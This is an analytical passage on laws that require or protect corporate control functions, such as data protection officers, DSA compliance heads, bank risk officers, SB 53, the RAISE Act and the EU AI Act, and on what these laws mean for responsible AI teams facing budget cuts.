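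Few companies would volunteer their payroll records for such a study. A regulator could require them, much as eSafety made X disclose its headcounts.

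## Laws that require such a function or protect its head

In several industries, the law requires companies to have a control function (a unit that checks the risks other departments take) and limits what executives can do to it. If executives can't legally close such a unit, it may hardly matter which department it belongs to. On this view, a responsible AI team should worry less about its place on the organisation chart than about getting a legal mandate.

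Laws differ in what they protect. Some require only certain work, such as a yearly risk assessment, which a company can buy from a consultant after dismissing its own staff. Others require the company to fill a post, but not to keep the person who now holds it. Limits on removal protect that person but not their staff, whose jobs depend on whether the law also requires adequate resources. A right to report to the board doesn't directly save any jobs, but it lets the head of the team tell the directors what a cut would do.

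### Data protection officers

The GDPR combines most of these protections. Article 38 covers data protection officers, who monitor whether an organisation follows the law. The employer must involve the officer in every data protection issue "properly and in a timely manner", give her the resources she needs, and let her report directly to the highest level of management. Nobody may instruct her on how to carry out her tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for performing them. Thomas Helbing's *Position of the Data Protection Officer*, a legal commentary, explains that the same rules apply to officers whom a company appoints voluntarily and to those who are outside contractors.

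At the imagined recruitment company, such an officer should hear about the applicant-ranking tool while its design can still change, because the tool processes applicants' personal data. On paper she has the embedded analyst's early access and the central reviewer's independence, but Article 38 doesn't give her the power to stop the launch.

Whether the law protects a data protection officer's job in a budget cut depends on the country, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Leistritz* (2022) shows. In January 2018 a woman identified in the judgment as LH became head of legal affairs at Leistritz, a German company, and about two weeks later she also became its data protection officer. In July the company gave her notice, saying it was restructuring and would outsource both its in-house legal work and its data protection.

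According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz*, German law required Leistritz to have a data protection officer, though the GDPR did not. At the time, Germany required one wherever at least ten people regularly worked on automated processing of personal data. An employer could dismiss a required officer only for "just cause", meaning something serious enough to end employment without notice, and this protection lasted for a year after the officer left the role. The German courts that first heard the case decided that a restructuring was not just cause, so the dismissal of Leistritz's officer, LH, was invalid.

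Leistritz appealed to the Federal Labour Court, which asked the European court whether the GDPR allowed a country to protect officers more strongly than the GDPR itself does. If it didn't, Leistritz would win. Most German legal writers thought the extra protection was employment law and therefore a matter for Germany. A minority objected that it put companies under economic pressure to keep the same officer for a long time.

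The European court ruled that countries may add such protection as long as it doesn't undermine the GDPR's aims. A rule would undermine them if it stopped a company from dismissing an officer who was no longer qualified or failed to do the job. The German rule therefore stood, and LH's dismissal was void under it.

Under the ruling, officers in countries without a similar rule have less protection. The court held that the GDPR prohibits dismissing an officer for reasons connected with her tasks, but was not meant to govern her whole employment relationship. A genuine restructuring that abolishes her job therefore seems lawful under the GDPR alone, provided someone else takes over any duties the law still requires. The company can even outsource the role, as Leistritz planned, because the GDPR allows an officer to work under a service contract.

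The German rule helps most when nobody can prove the employer's motive. Suppose an officer delays a product in March and the company abolishes her job in May. Under the GDPR alone, she would probably have to prove that the delay was the reason, while the company could point to the other jobs it cut. Under the German rule, saving money isn't a good enough reason to dismiss her, so a court doesn't have to determine the executives' motive.

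Even so, the German rule protects only the officer. If she has nine assistants and the company dismisses them all while cutting 10% of its workforce, her office loses 90% of its posts, nine times the company-wide rate, without any breach of the rule on dismissing the officer. The assistants could point to the GDPR's requirement for necessary resources, but it doesn't specify how many people are necessary.

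Germany also offers a way to test whether mandates preserve these posts. In November 2019 it raised the threshold for appointing an officer from 10 people to 20. A researcher could compare companies with 10 to 19 such staff, many of which no longer had to have an officer, with companies just above the new threshold. If the smaller companies soon gave up their officers, the mandate had been preserving those posts. The posts had gained other supporters if the companies kept them, as antidiscrimination offices did in the United States in the 1980s.

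### Platforms and banks

Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations and has "sufficient authority, stature and resources". Its head must be a senior manager who reports directly to the management body, roughly the board of directors, and the company can't remove the head without that body's prior approval. According to Prighter, the Digital Markets Act has the same rule for "gatekeeper" companies, which control access to large digital markets.

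EU banks have had a stricter rule for longer. *Title VII Prudential Supervision*, part of a 2013 banking directive, requires a bank to get approval from the management body "in its supervisory function" before removing its head of risk, which means the directors must decide as overseers of the bank's managers. Article 41 has no such condition, so if a platform's board consists mostly of executives, those who want to remove the head of compliance may also be the ones who approve the removal.

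The directive also requires banks to involve the risk function in all material risk management decisions. European law therefore gives risk officers much of the standing that Ellul and Yerramilli linked to smaller losses at American banks.

These laws specify placement as part of the mandate, which makes it hard to argue that a mandate matters more than placement. Data protection officers and heads of compliance must report directly to the highest level of management, and banks and platforms must keep their control functions separate from operations. A company that moved its compliance staff into a product group would probably break the law. If these functions turn out to be unusually secure, their legally required reporting line may be part of the reason.

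Article 41 protects the people who check how a platform handles harmful content, but not the moderators who handle it. Meta and TikTok were both subject to the article when they cut moderators in 2025 and 2026. Compliance officers must make sure that the company takes effective measures against serious risks, so they could object that too few moderators remained, but they would still have to persuade the board. Comparing cuts to compliance staff with cuts to moderators at the two companies would show how much the law protected compliance staff.

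### Separating compliance from the lawyers

In guidance published in November 2023, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services advised health-care companies to have their compliance officers report directly to the chief executive or the board, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2023). Under the guidance, compliance officers should not lead or report to the legal or finance department, give legal or financial advice, or supervise anyone who does. Organisation theory, by contrast, suggests that a legal department is one of the safest places for a responsible AI team.

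A compliance officer looks for misconduct that the general counsel may later have to defend. If she finds that a hospital has been overcharging the government, a lawyer who is also her boss may want to limit who hears about it. Kusserow (2023), in *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel*, calls combining the two roles a potential conflict of interest and reports that lawyers still oversaw the compliance officer in 15% of organisations.

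Law360's *HHS Publishes New Federal Compliance Guidelines* (2023) notes that the guidance is not binding. But the health-care law firm Hall Render notes that the inspector general already largely required this separation in corporate integrity agreements, which companies typically sign when they settle fraud allegations. Like the Federal Trade Commission's privacy orders against Twitter and Meta, these agreements can require an individual company to do what the general rules only recommend.

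The inspector general's advice is about independence, and it may be right on that point even if legal departments protect budgets better. An AI team that followed the advice would lose the legal department's protection, so it would need the board to protect its budget as well as listen to its warnings.

### California and New York

Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The third law, in Illinois, also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

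*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) shows how similar the two laws are. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic" risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An applicant-ranking tool that is unfair to parents falls far below that threshold, so neither law protects most corporate AI ethics teams.

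Safety teams at the largest developers get only slightly more legal support. Each developer must describe its "internal governance practices", but neither law requires a safety team, a head of safety or any staffing level, and neither restricts removing the person in charge. The closest thing to a required post in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is its requirement for three named contacts, the first of whom must receive the state's inquiries.

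An earlier draft of New York's Act, published by the State Senate, would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. A yearly outside audit would have examined their "designation and empowerment". The draft would also have banned retaliation against employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who disclosed serious risks. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, the Act still required designated senior personnel before its 2026 amendment. The amended Act contains none of these protections.

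The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's law gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the board every quarter on their reports. Because the protection depends on a person's tasks, it applies equally in a central office, a product group and a legal department.

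This part of the law protects staff from retaliation for reporting, but it doesn't otherwise protect their jobs. A developer that closes its safety team to save money does not break it by dismissing members who have never reported anything. Members who have made a protected report are in a stronger position, because the burden of proof in a retaliation case can shift to the developer. The law therefore gives worried staff a reason to put their concerns in writing before a round of layoffs.

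Early drafts of the law covered contractors, directors and corporate officers, but the San Francisco Public Press reports that the final amendment narrowed the protection to company employees. Developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. The law also leaves out staff at outside evaluation firms. A regulator can fine a developer only $10,000 for retaliating, but an employee can also sue for damages.

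The fines for breaking the main rules are larger. California's can reach $1 million per violation, and New York's can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 4% under the GDPR. The same $1 million would pay five safety staff $200,000 each for one year. Even if dismissing them guaranteed one such fine, the developer would break even in the first year and save money after that. A first fine alone is therefore a poor argument for keeping the team, though repeated fines or bad publicity could change this calculation.

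Both laws also require a large developer to follow its own published framework, and this less obvious provision may be more useful. If the framework gives a safety officer the power to delay a launch, or allows only the board to remove her, the attorney general can enforce those terms. The developer may change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. So a company could still weaken a rule like the one that required OpenAI to pause development in August 2026, or close a team named in its framework, but it would have to do so publicly.

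How much this helps will depend on enforcement. In November 2026 New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### The EU AI Act and its later deadlines

The EU AI Act applies to much more ordinary software. It treats tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, so it would cover the imagined recruitment company if the company sold the ranking tool in Europe. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff and how the provider manages resources. The article does not require an independent head of AI compliance or restrict the removal of whoever does the job.

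Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models commit to more. Under its safety and security chapter, they must define who is responsible for the most serious risks at every level of the organisation, and give those people appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power. The inclusion of computing power is useful because a safety team can keep all its members and still be unable to run its tests. But the code doesn't protect the people responsible for these risks from removal either.

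| Rules | Required post | Resources | Access to the top | Limit on removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data protection officer, in many organisations | Whatever the tasks require | Reports directly to top management | Not for performing her tasks; Germany requires just cause |
| Digital Services Act | Head of compliance | "Sufficient" | Reports directly to the board | Board approval |
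| EU banking directive (2013) | Head of risk | "Sufficient" | Direct access to the board where necessary | Approval of the board as overseer |
| California, SB 53 | None | No set level | Quarterly updates to the board on staff reports | None, but a ban on retaliation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Contact persons only | No set level | None | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None | Provider must plan for them | None | None |
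| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Defined responsibilities | "Appropriate" | Board-level oversight of risk | None |

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

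The delay is a problem for any team that justified its budget by the deadline. Suppose the head of responsible AI at the recruitment company had won funding for five posts, at $200,000 a year each, to prepare for the August 2026 deadline. The finance director could now propose cutting the posts and hiring again just before December 2027. This would save up to about $1.3 million over 16 months, minus the cost of dismissing and replacing staff.

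The head of responsible AI could reasonably reply that new staff would need months to learn the product, and that redesigning the ranking tool could take even longer. Discrimination law also already applies, and customers may ask for evidence before the new duties begin. But executives who have seen one deadline move may expect the next to move too. In interviews, ethics staff said that preparing for regulation was their most effective argument, but it is safer to base that argument on a law already in force.

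### Filling a required post cheaply

Even a law in force may not cost a company much. A platform's compliance function may consist of "one or more" officers, including its head, so one person with sufficient resources could in theory be enough. A small bank may give the risk role to another senior employee if this creates no conflict of interest. Companies can also outsource the data protection officer's role or give it to someone who has another job, as Leistritz did when it appointed its head of legal affairs.

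In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the European court ruled that data protection officers may have other duties as long as these don't create a conflict of interest, according to JD Supra's summary. The officer in that case had served X-FAB and several related companies.

Suppose an officer works 200 days a year and reviews 50 products, spending four days on each. The company replaces her with a contractor who works 50 days a year. The contractor can review 12 products as thoroughly as before, or spend one day on each of the 50, in which case the company can still report that it reviewed every product. Either way, someone still holds the post and its duties but has three-quarters less time to carry them out.

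The rule on conflicts of interest prevents some of the worst combinations of roles. According to another JD Supra article, an officer may not decide the aims and methods of data processing that she must then review, so the product director couldn't serve as data protection officer for the ranking tool. Microsoft's choice of Azure's chief technology officer as a deputy security officer might fail a similar test if one applied to security. But the rule doesn't prevent an officer from having far too little time for the job.

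The law firm CMS warns that adding AI governance to a privacy officer's job can overwork the officer and create a conflict between collecting as little data as possible and using large datasets to make an AI system more trustworthy. For example, an AI reviewer may need to know which applicants took parental leave to check whether the ranking tool is unfair to parents, while a privacy officer would normally prefer the company not to ask. The American health guidance allows one person to run both compliance and privacy, but advises companies to provide adequate resources for both.

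The post is useful even if the company spends little on it, because the officer has a legal right of access to top management and the company must reassign her duties if she leaves. How much work she can do depends on whether regulators enforce the vague rules on resources. They could start by asking how many products she reviewed last year and how many days she spent on each.
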